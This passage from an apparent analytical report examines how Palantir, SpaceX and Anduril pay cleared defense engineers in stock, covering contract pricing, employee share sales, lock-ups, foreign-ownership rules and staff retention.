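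Palantir protested to the Government Accountability Office and lost in May 2016. It sued in the Court of Federal Claims on June 30. The next day, more than six months after asking for bids, the government produced a written determination that the system was not a commercial item. The court found that the Army had acted arbitrarily and barred it from awarding the contract until it complied with the 1994 law. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in September 2018.

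The courts required the Army to properly consider commercial products first, but did not order it to buy Gotham, and it could still have rejected commercial products for good reasons. The appeals court accepted that the law does not require agencies to document these determinations, though the record has to be good enough for a judge to review. Steven Schooner wrote in *Commercial Products and Services* that the decision appeared to revive an old requirement, but in his subtitle he raised the possibility that it was "Much Ado About Nothing." Palantir credits enforcement of the 1994 law with a significant increase in its federal business, and says that it does not take contracts for custom development.

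If an agency buys a software license at a fixed price of $10 million a year, it owes that amount whether Palantir assigns three engineers or eight, and whether it pays them in cash, RSUs or options that later make them rich. Under a cost-type contract, the engineers' pay would be part of the bill, and government auditors could question its amount and form. Sellers of commercial products are also generally exempt from giving the government certified cost data, so the contracting officer judges the price mostly against the market.

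In 2025 the direct cost of providing Palantir's software and services was 18 percent of revenue, and that included only $65 million of the company's $684 million in stock pay. Most of the rest went to people in sales, administration and research, whom Palantir pays from the revenue left after direct costs. This works only as long as agencies accept Palantir's price. The company lists as risks a repeal or narrower reading of the 1994 law, and customers who would rather keep paying for programmers' labor.

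## SpaceX: employee share sales, foreign investors and the 2026 IPO

SpaceX stayed private for 24 years, longer than Palantir, but its employees could sell their stock much more easily. For about a decade before its initial public offering (IPO) in June 2026, the company organized share sales for staff roughly twice a year. Elon Musk founded SpaceX in 2002 to build cheaper rockets. It now launches many US military and spy satellites and runs Starlink, a satellite internet service. In February 2026 it took over xAI, Musk's AI company, which already owned the social network X.

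SpaceX disclosed its finances in a prospectus, the document a company files with the SEC before selling shares to the public. The June 2026 version lists security clearances among the company's risks. Some government contracts require SpaceX to keep facility clearances and certain employees to hold personnel clearances. Like Palantir, SpaceX warns that it could lose classified work if it cannot hire or keep enough cleared people. About a fifth of its $18.7 billion revenue in 2025 came from federal agencies. Reuters reported in 2024 that one of them, the National Reconnaissance Office, was paying SpaceX $1.8 billion under a classified contract to build hundreds of spy satellites.

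The rocket business earns most of its revenue from fixed-price contracts, so the engineers' stock does not change what the agency pays, as with Palantir's software licenses. SpaceX keeps whatever it saves on a launch, and it has tied some options to lower costs. Most of a 2022 grant to Bret Johnsen, the chief financial officer, vests in steps as the cost of putting a ton into orbit falls by 50, 80 and 90 percent.

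### Cash or stock

SpaceX lets employees take part of their pay in stock if they want it. The prospectus gives the most detail about Gwynne Shotwell, the company's president, who took part in what SpaceX calls a "broader employee equity election program." Her salary in 2025 was about $1.08 million. She took $353,077 of it in cash and the rest as 19,650 RSUs, half of which vested in May and half in November. They were worth $727,050 when she received them, at $37 a share. At the IPO price of $135, the same number of shares would have been worth $2.65 million. (All SpaceX share prices here allow for a five-for-one stock split in May 2026.)

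Shotwell could also choose the form of her long-term award, which had a target value of $5 million. She could take a fifth of it in cash or in RSUs that vested after six months. She could take the rest as cash or RSUs, either vesting over five years, or as options vesting over six. She chose options for this $4 million portion and received them on 324,325 shares. At $37 a share, $4 million would have come to about 108,000 RSUs, so SpaceX seems to have offered three options in place of each RSU.

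An engineer offered the same terms in May 2025 on an award of about $24,700 could have taken the cash, 667 RSUs, or 2,000 options with a strike price of $37.

| Share price when she sells | Cash | 667 RSUs | 2,000 options |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $30 | $24,700 | $20,000 | Nothing |
| $55.50 | $24,700 | $37,000 | $37,000 |
| $135 | $24,700 | $90,000 | $196,000 |

She would have done better with options than with RSUs only at share prices above $55.50. At the IPO price, her options had a paper gain of $196,000, but none had vested. On SpaceX's six-year schedule, 20 percent of a grant vests after two years and the rest vests monthly over the next four. Her first 400 options would vest in May 2027, almost a year after the listing, and about 33 more would vest each month until May 2031. When the share price fell to $114.92 in August 2026, her paper gain shrank to about $156,000.

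SpaceX also uses the common four-year schedule. On that schedule, 500 of her options would have vested by the IPO, with a gain of $49,000. Most RSUs also start to vest within a year. Before the IPO, SpaceX moved one vesting date from May to April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Moves Up Vesting Schedule for Employee Shares Before IPO* (2026). Employees had been worried about how much stock they could sell when the company listed.

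People who joined earlier made far more. Executives' options had a strike price of $4.40 in April 2020, $11.20 in April 2022 and $19.40 in May 2024. If SpaceX had used the same three-for-one rate in 2020, a $24,700 award would have come to about 16,800 options, with a gain of $2.2 million at the IPO price.

Employees could also buy stock out of their wages. Under the main stock purchase plan, SpaceX collects payroll deductions for six months and then buys shares for employees at a discount. As amended for the IPO, the plan lets them pay as little as 85 percent of the share price at the start or the end of the period, whichever is lower. If the price rose from $37 to $42.40 over the period, an employee could pay $31.45 a share, for an immediate gain of 35 percent. The law governing such plans limits each employee to $25,000 worth of stock a year. A second plan, which SpaceX cancelled in April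 2026, sold shares at full price.

If her terms resemble Shotwell's, a cleared engineer who is uneasy about owning part of a company whose secret work she knows can take cash in place of some stock.

### What the stock cost SpaceX

SpaceX's stock-based compensation more than doubled in 2025, from $784 million to $1.947 billion. Almost all of the increase came from xAI and X. SpaceX did not own them that year, but after the merger it presented its accounts as if the companies had already been combined. A breakdown by business separates stock compensation for rocket engineers from that for AI researchers.

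| Year | Space | Starlink and other connectivity | AI and X | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | $427 million | $249 million | $3 million | $679 million |
| 2024 | $472 million | $296 million | $16 million | $784 million |
| 2025 | $515 million | $369 million | $1,063 million | $1,947 million |

More than half of the 2025 figure for AI and X was a $588 million expense for RSUs that X had granted its staff in 2023. The RSUs would vest only if someone bought the company or it went public, and accounting rules required X to record the expense when it dropped that condition in 2025. In the space business, stock pay was 12 to 13 percent of revenue in all three years, slightly below Palantir's 15 percent for 2025.

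The totals for options are also a misleading guide to what the staff held. All outstanding options together had a paper gain of $37.2 billion at the end of 2025, but that figure includes options on xAI and X stock, and Musk himself held about 70 percent of the options.

### Who bought the employees' shares

SpaceX bought some of its employees' stock itself, at the current appraised value, if they had held it for more than six months.

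| Period | SpaceX's purchases | Sellers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | $920 million | Current and former employees, and other shareholders |
| 2025 | $522 million | Current and former employees |
| January to March 2026 | $1,396 million | Current and former employees, and outside investors |

The last figure includes preferred stock, which investors typically hold. SpaceX's interim accounts, in the same prospectus, give a higher figure of $1,933 million for the quarter's purchases from existing shareholders. They separately list $2,413 million that went to current and former xAI employees as part of the merger. None of these figures shows how much the rocket engineers sold.

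In 2025 Musk's trust bought $1,421 million of stock from current and former employees, nearly three times as much as SpaceX did. Outside investors also bought stock in the sales, so SpaceX's own purchases understate what employees received in a typical tender offer.

Musk was a convenient buyer for a cleared company because he was already its controlling shareholder and an American citizen, so his purchases brought in no new owner for the security agency to assess. But he also knew more about SpaceX than the people selling to him. If his trust paid $42.40 a share, the appraised value in October 2025, the shares it bought had more than tripled in value by the IPO. The figures in the option table imply that a share was already worth about $85 by the end of December. The ban on insider trading also covers private companies, but an employee who felt cheated would have had to show that Musk had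 withheld important information.

A former employee who spent most of the 2010s at SpaceX told Roytburg (2026), in *How SpaceX's most-feared trading day turned into a 6% rally*, that staff had to guess how much stock to ask to sell, because the company often cut requests to a single-digit percentage of a person's holding. Someone with $1 million in stock might therefore have sold less than $100,000 worth in a round. With two rounds a year, she could still have paid for a house over several years, and would not have had to borrow against her shares the way some former Palantir employees did.

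### Control over former employees

SpaceX decided who could take part in these sales. In March 2024, TechCrunch reported on internal documents that let the company exclude current and former employees who had been dishonest with it or broken its written policies. SpaceX could also buy back vested stock within six months of an employee's departure, and could pay nothing for it if the employee had been fired for cause.

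Few companies have the right to take back vested stock, because employees think of it as pay they have already earned. A former employee excluded from SpaceX's share sales kept her stock, but while the company was private she might have no practical way to sell it, even if it was worth a great deal on paper. SpaceX could refuse to let former employees take part in a sale, whereas Palantir made them sign new contracts before each one.

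SpaceX had reasonable grounds for some control. A private company needs to know who its shareholders are, and one with clearances has more reason than most to prevent former staff from selling to strangers. A rule against dishonesty might also deter people from leaking trade secrets. But "written policies" covers far more than leaks, and SpaceX itself decided whether someone had broken them. A cleared engineer who wanted to tell the government about a security lapse would have known that her employer could exclude her from the next sale. Federal law protects contractors' employees from reprisals for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing, but a former employee might have to litigate for years to show why SpaceX had excluded her.

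The IPO removed most of that power, since shareholders can now sell on the stock exchange without the company's permission. SpaceX may still have the right to buy back stock. The IPO lock-up exempted shares that an employee transfers to SpaceX when her job ends and shares that SpaceX has an option to repurchase. Many lock-ups have similar exceptions, so the wording does not prove that SpaceX still uses the terms TechCrunch described.

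### Chinese investors

A company that can choose its shareholders can also keep out foreign ones. A Delaware lawsuit showed how SpaceX handled Chinese investors. In 2021 Leo Group, a listed Chinese company, put $50 million into a fund meant to buy SpaceX stock. Iqbaljit Kahlon, an investor who had long dealt in SpaceX shares, managed the fund. After Leo announced the investment and the press reported it, SpaceX complained to Kahlon, who removed Leo from the fund. Leo then sued.

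Joshua Kaplan and Justin Elliott reported on the testimony for ProPublica in March 2025. Johnsen testified that SpaceX had no formal policy on investment from countries the United States regards as adversaries, but that he asked fund managers to avoid Chinese, Russian, Iranian and North Korean owners because they could make government contracts harder to win. Kahlon said SpaceX accepted Chinese investors if they came through offshore vehicles in places such as the Cayman Islands. In October 2025, ProPublica reported other testimony in which Kahlon said that some Chinese investors held SpaceX stock directly.

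SpaceX did not answer ProPublica's questions, so Johnsen's testimony is the main public account from the company. Both men had reasons to tell the story as they did, since Johnsen had contracts to protect and Kahlon was defending himself against an investor that accused him of mistreating it. They agreed that SpaceX did not ban Chinese investment outright, but differed on how strongly the company discouraged it. The reports did not establish how much Chinese investors owned or whether any had learned secret information.

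The FOCI rules don't ban Chinese shareholders either. Leo's $50 million would have bought less than a tenth of 1 percent of SpaceX, far below the 5 percent reporting threshold. Indirect holdings count, so a Chinese investor's stake is still treated as Chinese if she holds it through a Cayman fund. But the fund can make her much harder to identify, and SpaceX can't reliably add up the holdings of investors from one country if it doesn't know who is behind each fund.

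The threshold could also be easier to reach than it looks, because it applies to each class of stock. By 2026, SpaceX had issued more than a dozen series of preferred shares, some of them small. Investors paid only about $295 million for all of Series L. If the security agency treated each series as a class, SpaceX would have had to list on its form a foreign fund that bought $15 million of Series L, even though the fund owned a tiny part of the company.

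Such a holder would still have had almost no say in how the company was run. Musk has about 84 percent of the votes, partly through shares that carry ten votes each, and holders of those shares elect just over half of the board. Most employee options were for Class C stock, which had no votes until SpaceX converted it to ordinary Class A stock at the IPO.

Besides voting, a large investor may receive financial reports, meet executives or learn about contracts before the public does. The security agency can consider this access even when the stake is small. CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks, can also examine some small stakes in companies with sensitive technology if the investor gets a board seat or technical information. A passive investor in one of Kahlon's funds would probably have received neither.

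SpaceX's foreign customers may be a more obvious entry on its FOCI form than its shareholders. The form also covers revenue from foreign persons, and SpaceX recorded about 31 percent of its 2025 revenue outside the United States. A cleared company can evidently have many foreign customers, as long as it reports them and none of them can direct its work.

The IPO has made small foreign holdings almost impossible to police. Anyone with a suitable brokerage account can buy SpaceX stock, and the banks offered shares in America, Japan, Australia and Europe. Investors must disclose their holdings to the SEC if they pass 5 percent of the Class A stock, which would be worth about $50 billion at the IPO price. SpaceX is now like the older listed contractors, whose shares foreigners trade every day. The government accepts this because a few thousand shares bought on an exchange give their owner no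 access to the company. The Chinese stakes that ProPublica reported raised a harder question, because SpaceX was private at the time and had more control over who its shareholders were.

### The staggered lock-up

SpaceX raised about $86 billion in its June 2026 IPO, the largest on record, by selling only 4 to 5 percent of its stock (Fortune, 2026). Existing shareholders owned the rest. They could have swamped the market if they had all been free to sell on the same day, so SpaceX let them sell in stages.

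Musk agreed not to sell for 366 days. Certain other shareholders accepted restrictions on some of their stock that will end in stages during 2027. Everyone else, which would include most employees, had a standard 180-day lock-up.

| Date in 2026 | What set the date | Part of the standard group's shares released |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 6 | Second trading day after second-quarter results | 20% |
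| August 20, September 9 and 24, October 9 and 24 | 70, 90, 105, 120 and 135 days after the prospectus | 7% each time |
| October 22 | Second trading day after third-quarter results | 28% |
| December 8 | 180 days after the prospectus | The remaining 17% |

SpaceX would have released another 10 percent in August if the stock had traded at least 30 percent above the IPO price for five of the ten trading days up to the results, but it had fallen well below $135. The last shares unlock after the market closes on December 8 (Carter, 2026, *Spacex IPO Lockup Expiration Date*). An employee with 10,000 vested shares could have sold 2,000 on August 6 and a total of 8,300 before the final release.

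Until the lock-up on their shares ended, employees could not borrow against them or hedge against a fall in the price. They could sell enough to cover taxes on newly vested stock. With SpaceX's permission, they could also adopt a pre-set trading plan, as long as it did not sell locked shares. An engineer about to join a secret program could therefore arrange her sales before the lock-up ended. SpaceX also reserved up to 5 percent of the IPO for employees and others whom its executives selected, and anyone who bought through that program could sell those shares immediately.

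Many investors expected employees to rush to sell on August 6. The release that day allowed holders to sell up to 912 million shares, more than the company had sold in the IPO. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Why SpaceX’s earnings will likely be followed by a wave* thought most of these shares would be sold, since the holders had waited for years and paid very little. The stock fell nearly 14 percent on August 5. It rose 6.1 percent to $114.92 on August 6, according to KIRO 7 (2026).

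The former employee who spoke to Roytburg knew of no plan for a mass sale. Former colleagues had formed informal groups, but mainly to deal with the financial advisers who were suddenly pursuing them. He thought people felt little urgency because "we've had chances over the past 10 years." Gavin Baker, a fund manager and early SpaceX investor, had also argued in June that the insiders who wanted to sell had already done so, as reported in TechNews' *SpaceX 內部人想賣的早賣了* (2026).

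Baker had an obvious interest in calming the market, and one former employee can't speak for thousands. The rise in the share price is also weaker evidence than it seems, because traders who expected heavy selling had already sold, and some of them bought the stock back that day. At the opening bell, about 7 million shares, worth roughly $750 million, changed hands in a single trade. The market absorbed that sale easily, whoever the seller was, so employees may have sold a great deal without pushing the price down.

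Those who waited to sell could get a higher price for a time. The stock reached $159.28 in late trading after the third-quarter results on October 20, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Shares Rise 7.77% After Earnings, Exceed TipRanks Range* (2026). Selling 2,000 shares at that price would have brought in about $89,000 more than selling them at the August 6 close.

### Whether newly rich employees leave

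The IPO enriched thousands of current and former workers, from rocket designers to baristas (Revell, 2026, *How the historic SpaceX IPO is turning everyday workers into overnight millionaires*). Palantir warns investors that employees with valuable stock may feel free to quit. SpaceX runs the same risk, and those who quit may include cleared engineers it spent years training on programs that few others know.

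The best evidence on this question comes from *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), by the economist Shai Bernstein. The paper studies companies that filed for an IPO in the United States between 1985 and 2003, comparing about 1,500 that completed it with just over 300 that withdrew and stayed private. A simple comparison of public and private companies would prove little, because companies tend to go public at a particular stage of growth.

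These groups could still have differed, for instance if the weaker companies were the ones that withdrew. Bernstein therefore used movements in the Nasdaq index during the two months after each filing. More companies cancel their IPOs when the market falls, whatever the quality of their engineers, so he could compare companies that went public partly because of a favorable market with similar ones that were unlucky. He tracked individual inventors through patents, which name both the inventor and the company that owns the invention. If an inventor's next patent belonged to another company, he knew she had moved.

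Inventors at companies that went public were 18 percent more likely to leave. The quality of the companies' own inventions, measured by how often later patents cited them, fell by about 40 percent. The inventors who stayed also produced less influential work. But the companies found it easier to hire new inventors and buy technology from other firms.

Money is a plausible reason for the departures, but the study does not separate its effect from those of other changes that come with going public. These include quarterly reports, more cautious managers and investors who dislike long projects, any of which might lead an inventor to leave. The method also misses people who retire or stop patenting, although losing them would hurt a cleared company just as much. Patents are also a poor measure of secret work, because the government can order an inventor to keep an application secret and many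 companies prefer not to file.

The effect may be smaller at SpaceX for two reasons. Employees had been able to sell some stock for years before the IPO, so those most eager to take the money and leave had probably already left. Many employees would also forfeit a lot of unvested stock by leaving. At the end of 2025, SpaceX and its AI businesses still had $4.8 billion of stock compensation to expense as awards vested, over an average of 3.2 years. The engineer with 2,000 options from May 2025 would forfeit all of them if she resigned before May 2027.

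However, employees who joined before about 2021 have mostly vested stock, at very low strike prices. They are also the most experienced and would be the hardest to replace. New grants could keep some of them, but an engineer who already has $10 million may not stay for another $200,000.

The reported departures of 2026 were from the AI business. Wayt's *The SpaceXAI Exodus* counted more than 50 researchers and engineers who had left since the merger in February. Market Briefs, a newsletter, suggested that the chance to sell stock was one cause. But the count includes people the company fired or laid off, and rivals such as Meta were hiring AI researchers at the time. The count is also very weak evidence about departures among rocket engineers with clearances, for whom there are no comparable figures.

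Engineers can also leave SpaceX without leaving classified work. An engineer who moves to another cleared contractor can usually keep using her clearance, if the new employer sponsors her and she hasn't been away too long. The government program she leaves loses her, but she may join another one. The government loses more when she retires at 40 or joins a company that does no classified work. Anyone counting departures from SpaceX would need to separate these cases to tell whether employees' stock had weakened the government's supply of cleared engineers.

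## Anduril: stock pay at a private weapons maker

An engineer who leaves SpaceX with a clearance could take it to Anduril, which makes drones, missiles, surveillance towers and the software that links them. Palmer Luckey, who had sold the virtual-reality company Oculus to Facebook, started Anduril in 2017 with four others, three of them from Palantir. Anduril is private, so its employees depend on the company to arrange share sales, as SpaceX's did until June 2026.

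### Investors pay for development

Contractors have traditionally waited for the Pentagon to specify a weapon and then developed it at the government's expense, often under a cost-type contract. Anduril usually develops a product with its own money and then offers it to the military. According to Harrison in *Anduril Industries*, the company spent more than 60 percent of its revenue on research and development in 2025, compared with single-digit percentages at the older contractors. On revenue of $2.2 billion, that would be over $1.3 billion. Harrison is a partner at Contrary, a venture capital firm that owns Anduril stock.

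A hypothetical example shows why this suits stock pay. Two companies each spend $100 million developing a drone. The first has a cost-type contract with an 8 percent fee, so it receives $108 million whether or not the military orders the drone. The second spends its investors' money, then sells drones for $500,000 that cost $300,000 to build. It recovers its development costs after selling 500 drones, and each additional 1,000 drones earn it $200 million. If the military buys none, the company loses $100 million.

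If a company sells finished drones, its stock can multiply in value, and so can its engineers' options. Development fees alone can't raise a company's stock much, although in practice a company paid to develop a drone would hope to make more money when the drone went into production. A buyer of finished drones pays an agreed price however well the engineers' stock does, as with Palantir's software and SpaceX's launches. Under a cost-type contract, federal rules limit what a contractor can charge the government for employees' stock.

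None of this depends on whether the military uses the drone in a secret program. The clearance rules don't ask who paid for development.

The government shares some of the cost of Anduril's newer projects. In October 2026, Anduril announced that it would invest $3.7 billion in a Maryland plant making submarine parts, and the Navy awarded it a related contract worth up to $2.9 billion. President Trump said the government would own about 40 percent of the shipyard (Williams, 2026, *Anduril wades into traditional shipbuilding arena with major submarine play*). Anduril still carries much of the risk because the Navy's payments depend on production.

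### Valuations and employee share sales

Investors valued Anduril at about $1 billion in 2019. Its valuation has since risen about ninetyfold, and the reported share sales for staff have grown with it.

| Date | Event | Valuation | Stock that staff could sell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summer 2024 | $1.5 billion funding round | $14 billion | None reported |
| Around the end of 2024 | Planned tender offer | $14 billion | More than $100 million |
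| June 2025 | $2.5 billion funding round | $30.5 billion | None reported |
| May 2026 | $5 billion funding round | $61 billion | None reported |
| October to November 2026 | Tender offer at $94.80 a share | About $90 billion | Up to about $1.3 billion |

The Information reported the first of these tender offers shortly before Trump returned to office in January 2025. Anduril was arranging for existing investors to buy the stock at the price of the previous summer's round, although private buyers elsewhere were already paying much more. Less than six months later, Founders Fund led the June 2025 round at more than twice that valuation (Mathews 2025, *With massive funding round and $31 billion valuation*). If the tender went ahead as planned, shares that an employee sold for $100,000 were worth about $200,000 by June.

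The investors who bought from her would have made that gain instead. They may also have known more about the company than she did, like Musk's trust when it bought from SpaceX employees. But she had no guarantee that the price would rise, and selling to existing investors added no new owner for the security agency to assess.

The October 2026 tender was much larger, at up to $1.3 billion, though actual sales may have been lower (Ramesh, 2026, *Anduril sets $90 billion valuation in employee share sale*). Current and former employees in 16 countries could take part, while earlier tenders had covered only the United States, Britain and Australia (Dina, 2026, *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May*). The offer ran from October 13 to November 9, exactly the 20 business days that securities rules require. Divided among the 7,651 employees that Harrison lists, the full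 $1.3 billion would come to about $170,000 each, not counting former staff.

Anduril's valuation rises faster than the value of each employee's shares because the company keeps issuing new ones. The May round priced shares at roughly $69, according to *Anduril Pre-IPO Shares*, an article by Nichols for startup investors. The company's valuation rose by 48 percent between May and October, but the value of one share, measured from that price, rose by only about 37 percent.

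A few people negotiate these prices. Founders Fund put $1 billion into the 2025 round, and one of its partners, Trae Stephens, is Anduril's co-founder and executive chairman. The fund already owned Anduril stock, so a higher price raised the paper value of its holdings. The price was not necessarily wrong, since other investors wanted more of that round than they could get, and in 2026 two different firms, Thrive Capital and Andreessen Horowitz, led a round at double the valuation. But employees have no daily market price against which to check the value of their shares.

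She also has reason to worry about how much growth the price assumes. At $90 billion, Anduril was worth about 41 times its 2025 revenue. *Anduril at $61B and defense tech's 2026 reset* (Smalera, 2026), published by a company that brokers private shares, reports that Lockheed Martin was trading at roughly 1.6 times its own revenue. At that multiple, Anduril would need about $56 billion in annual revenue to be worth $90 billion. Investors are betting on fast growth and higher profit margins, but some of the contracts behind that bet set a maximum for orders without committing the government to reach it. The Army can order up to $20 billion of goods and services under an agreement signed in March 2026. By May it had placed one major order, and about $19 billion remained optional.

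In July 2026 Reuters reported that Anduril was in talks to raise funding at a valuation of about $100 billion (Jeans and Wang, 2026, *Anduril in talks to raise funding at about $100 billion valuation*). The tender price three months later was about 10% lower. Common stock often sells for less than the shares issued in a funding round.

Anduril's timeline for a public listing keeps changing. The Information thought the listing could come as early as 2026. In July 2026 Brian Schimpf, the chief executive, said the company was in no hurry, and in October he said the tender gave employees cash without the distraction of a moving share price. In November Matt Steckman, the chief business officer, said he hoped for a listing within two years. Anduril had not filed a registration statement or named any underwriters, according to *Anduril says Wall Street is next* (Salley, 2026). The SEC lets companies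 submit drafts confidentially, so the lack of a public filing does not rule out early preparations. If the listing takes two years and a standard lock-up follows, employees might not be able to sell their shares freely before 2029.

### Salary and stock compared with other employers

Anduril advertises salaries but not the size of its stock grants. Its job posting *Senior Software Engineer, Maritime App* lists base pay of $168,000 to $252,000, and Anduril says there that most full-time offers include "highly competitive equity grants." Anduril advertised another senior software engineer job, in maritime robotics, at $220,000 to $292,000. The postings are undated, and the company calls its ranges estimates.

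A recruit therefore learns only from her offer letter how much stock she would get, whether it comes as options or RSUs, and how it vests. Those terms can matter as much as the number of shares. If her RSUs also require a public listing to vest, she will have no shares to sell in a tender unless Anduril waives that condition. If she has vested options instead, she could exercise them and sell the shares.

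| Employer and job | Base salary | Date | Stock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anduril, senior software engineer, maritime app | $168,000 to $252,000 | Undated | In most full-time offers |
| Anduril, senior software engineer, maritime robotics | $220,000 to $292,000 | Undated | In most full-time offers |
| Lockheed Martin, senior software engineer in an expensive state | Roughly $95,000 to $180,000 | About 2024 to 2025 | Mostly for senior staff |
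| Federal engineer at grade GS-13, Los Angeles area | About $123,000 to $160,000 | 2025 | None |

The Lockheed figure is the least reliable because it is an approximate range for several advertised jobs. Job titles also differ between companies, and a senior engineer at Anduril may have duties that Lockheed would give to someone a grade higher. The federal figure is more precise because it comes from a fixed pay scale, but matching a federal grade to a private job takes judgment, and an engineer one grade higher could earn up to about $189,000. Some agencies pay computer specialists more than the normal scale, and civil servants get a pension, which few private employers now offer.

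Even so, Anduril's salaries alone are much higher than the government's. The lowest salary in Anduril's lower-paying posting is above the top of the GS-13 range. The lowest salary in the higher-paying posting is above any on the general federal pay scale, which stopped at about $195,000 in 2025 and rose only slightly in 2026. Anduril offers a high salary as well as stock, whereas Palantir once capped salaries and asked recruits to accept stock instead.

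Suppose an engineer joined Anduril in May 2026 and received a hypothetical 2,400 RSUs that vest over four years, with a one-year cliff. At $69 a share, the grant would have been worth about $166,000, or $41,000 for each year of work. By October it would have been worth about $228,000, but she could not have sold any of it in the tender because none would have vested. A colleague who joined in 2021 would have had a fully vested grant.

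The delay also affects people who move into government. Michael Obadal, Trump's choice for under secretary of the Army, came from Anduril with stock he could not sell on an exchange.

### Waiting for a clearance

Many new employees at defense companies need a clearance they do not yet have, and getting one can take many months. The NISPOM rule lets a contractor request the investigation once a recruit has accepted a written job offer, before she starts work. The contractor may request clearances only for people who need them, so it can't build up a reserve of cleared engineers for contracts it might win.

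A company can either delay her start date until the clearance arrives, in which case she earns no salary and her stock does not begin to vest, or employ her at once on unclassified work at full pay. Vesting usually runs from the first day of work and depends on continued employment, so her stock would vest while she waited. She might also get an interim clearance, which allows some classified work before the investigation ends.

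The second arrangement is easier for a company that develops unclassified products. An engineer can write navigation software for a drone that Anduril is building with its own money, then move to a classified program once she is cleared. A contractor that does mostly classified work may have nothing useful for her to do before she is cleared, and no contract it can charge her time to.

Anduril advertises a factory-planning job that pays $147,000 to $195,000, with the usual offer of stock, and lists obtaining a Secret clearance as a requirement. This suggests that Anduril hires people for such jobs before they are cleared, though it is unclear from the posting what they do in the meantime.

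If the engineer with 2,400 RSUs got her clearance after eight months, she would still be four months short of her first vesting date. If the government refused it after 14 months, she would already have met the time condition on 700 RSUs. Anduril could then move her to uncleared work, where the other 1,700 would keep vesting, or dismiss her, in which case she would lose them. A refusal could therefore make her lose much of her stock, even though no security rule mentions such a loss.

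### Unofficial trading in Anduril stock

Many people outside Anduril want to own its shares, and employees who can't wait for the next tender may want to sell. Brokers connect the two groups, often through a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company or partnership set up to hold one investment. The SPV owns the shares, and the outside investors own stakes in the SPV. Forward contracts are also common. In these, an employee takes cash now and promises to hand over her shares once she is allowed to transfer them. Anduril's shareholder register would list the SPV in the first case and the employee in the second, but not the outside investors.

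Nichols put demand at about 1.7 times supply, with shares trading near $98, roughly 43 percent above the price in the latest funding round. Forge, a marketplace for private stock, says Anduril shares have traded there and that employees may be among the sellers. Nichols and Forge both have an interest in attracting buyers. *Anduril*, a listing by the broker Gracia Group, sought $200,000 of stock, either by direct transfer or through an SPV. A second Gracia Group listing offered a $3.5 million stake in an SPV, which could be sold without selling the shares themselves.

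Some sellers of Anduril stock have no shares. Giovanni Pennetta, a New York investment adviser, raised $10.5 million by falsely claiming access to the stock and spent $6.2 million of it on himself, including on vacations and luxury fashion. He was sentenced to four years in prison in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Investment Adviser Hit With SEC Suit Over Anduril Stock Scheme* (2026). Gerut (2026) describes another case in *Boiler room raised $74 million selling retirees SpaceX, Anduril, Anthropic, and Perplexity*, in which the SEC accused a sales operation of charging retirees huge hidden fees.

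Anduril has mainly responded in public by warning investors. After Pennetta's arrest in December 2025, a spokesman referred Jeans to a company memo saying that any investment offer that did not come through Anduril was "very likely a scam." The same week, Luckey accused the crypto firm AlphaTON of defrauding investors after it announced a $30 million investment in Anduril, and AlphaTON soon said it had cancelled the deal. Anthropic's published policy is stricter and voids any transfer of its shares to an SPV. Tender offers probably help Anduril more than warnings do, because an employee who can sell officially every year or two needs a broker less.

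In principle, the FOCI rules cover SPVs because Standard Form 328 counts indirect ownership. Small foreign investors would rarely appear on the form, however, because its threshold is 5 percent, and 5 percent of all Anduril's stock would have cost $4.5 billion at the October price. The threshold is easier to reach in an early class of stock, as with SpaceX's smaller series of preferred shares. Anduril's first large round, Series A, raised only $41 million, according to Dealroom's *Anduril*, so 5 percent of it originally cost about $2 million.

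The form covers forward contracts less well. The buyer cannot vote the shares or order their sale, so he does not meet the form's definition of a beneficial owner until he receives them. The question about foreign control would cover a contract that gave him a say in the company, but most contracts give him only a claim on the price.

Like SpaceX before its listing, Anduril can report only the owners it knows about. It can question an SPV listed on its shareholder register, but that SPV may belong to other SPVs. The rule proposed in May 2026 would not give companies a new way to identify the people who ultimately own them.

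Small hidden investors are unlikely to be a security risk, since they get no vote and no inside information. Cleared employees who sell privately are a more serious concern. An engineer who signs a forward contract through a broker may spend several years owing $500,000 worth of shares to a buyer she has never identified. If the buyer turned out to be foreign, an adjudicator could reasonably ask about the financial tie, and someone could use a dispute over delivery to pressure her. A company tender doesn't carry this risk, because the engineer is paid and owes the buyer nothing more.

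### Whether stock draws engineers into defense

Supporters of the startup model say it brings into defense talented people who would otherwise build advertising software. Anduril nearly doubled its workforce in 2025, Schimpf told investors in a letter quoted by Washington Technology's *Anduril hauls in $5B for Series H round* (2026).

Anduril's investors attribute its appeal to engineers more to its mission and people than to its stock. Andreessen Horowitz's *American Dynamism* (2019), which announced the firm's first investment in Anduril, argued that many talented people in Silicon Valley wanted to work on national security. Lux Capital's *A Serious Investment in a Serious Company* claimed that the best engineers want inventive colleagues and avoid the old contractors, which they see as bureaucratic. Contrary called Anduril a "talent vortex" and cited the engineers in its own network who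 had joined. All three firms profit if people believe these accounts, and none offers a comparison with companies that pay no stock. But investors have little reason to play down the appeal of stock, so their emphasis on other motives is notable.

Stock could still be necessary even if it is not what engineers talk about. An engineer who wants to work at Anduril because of its mission may also have an offer from Google that includes $150,000 of stock a year, and she might not be able to afford to choose Anduril without a comparable grant.

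Cash could also explain why engineers join Anduril. The company's salaries are high enough to attract many engineers from Lockheed or the government without any stock, and Google's stock is so easy to sell that it is almost cash. A weak job market is another possible cause. Large technology companies began cutting tens of thousands of jobs in late 2022, and engineers who had once avoided weapons work may have become less selective. Anduril's valuation, hiring and advantage as a stable employer all grew in the years that followed, so the timing doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

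When Palantir's stock stagnated, more people left, and the company responded with a 20 percent raise and later with cheaper stock options. This is limited evidence that stock helps keep people and that cash can partly replace it. SpaceX has better evidence because it lets employees choose between cash and stock, but it has not published their choices. If most cleared engineers there chose cash when the terms were equal, stock would look much less important.

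Lockheed employs more than 100,000 people, many of them cleared engineers, and gives few of them much stock. The government employs many more engineers and gives them none. Defense employers as a whole clearly do not need startup stock to hire. The claim that they need it is more plausible for software and AI engineers whom the largest technology companies also want to hire, but no one has tested it on that group.

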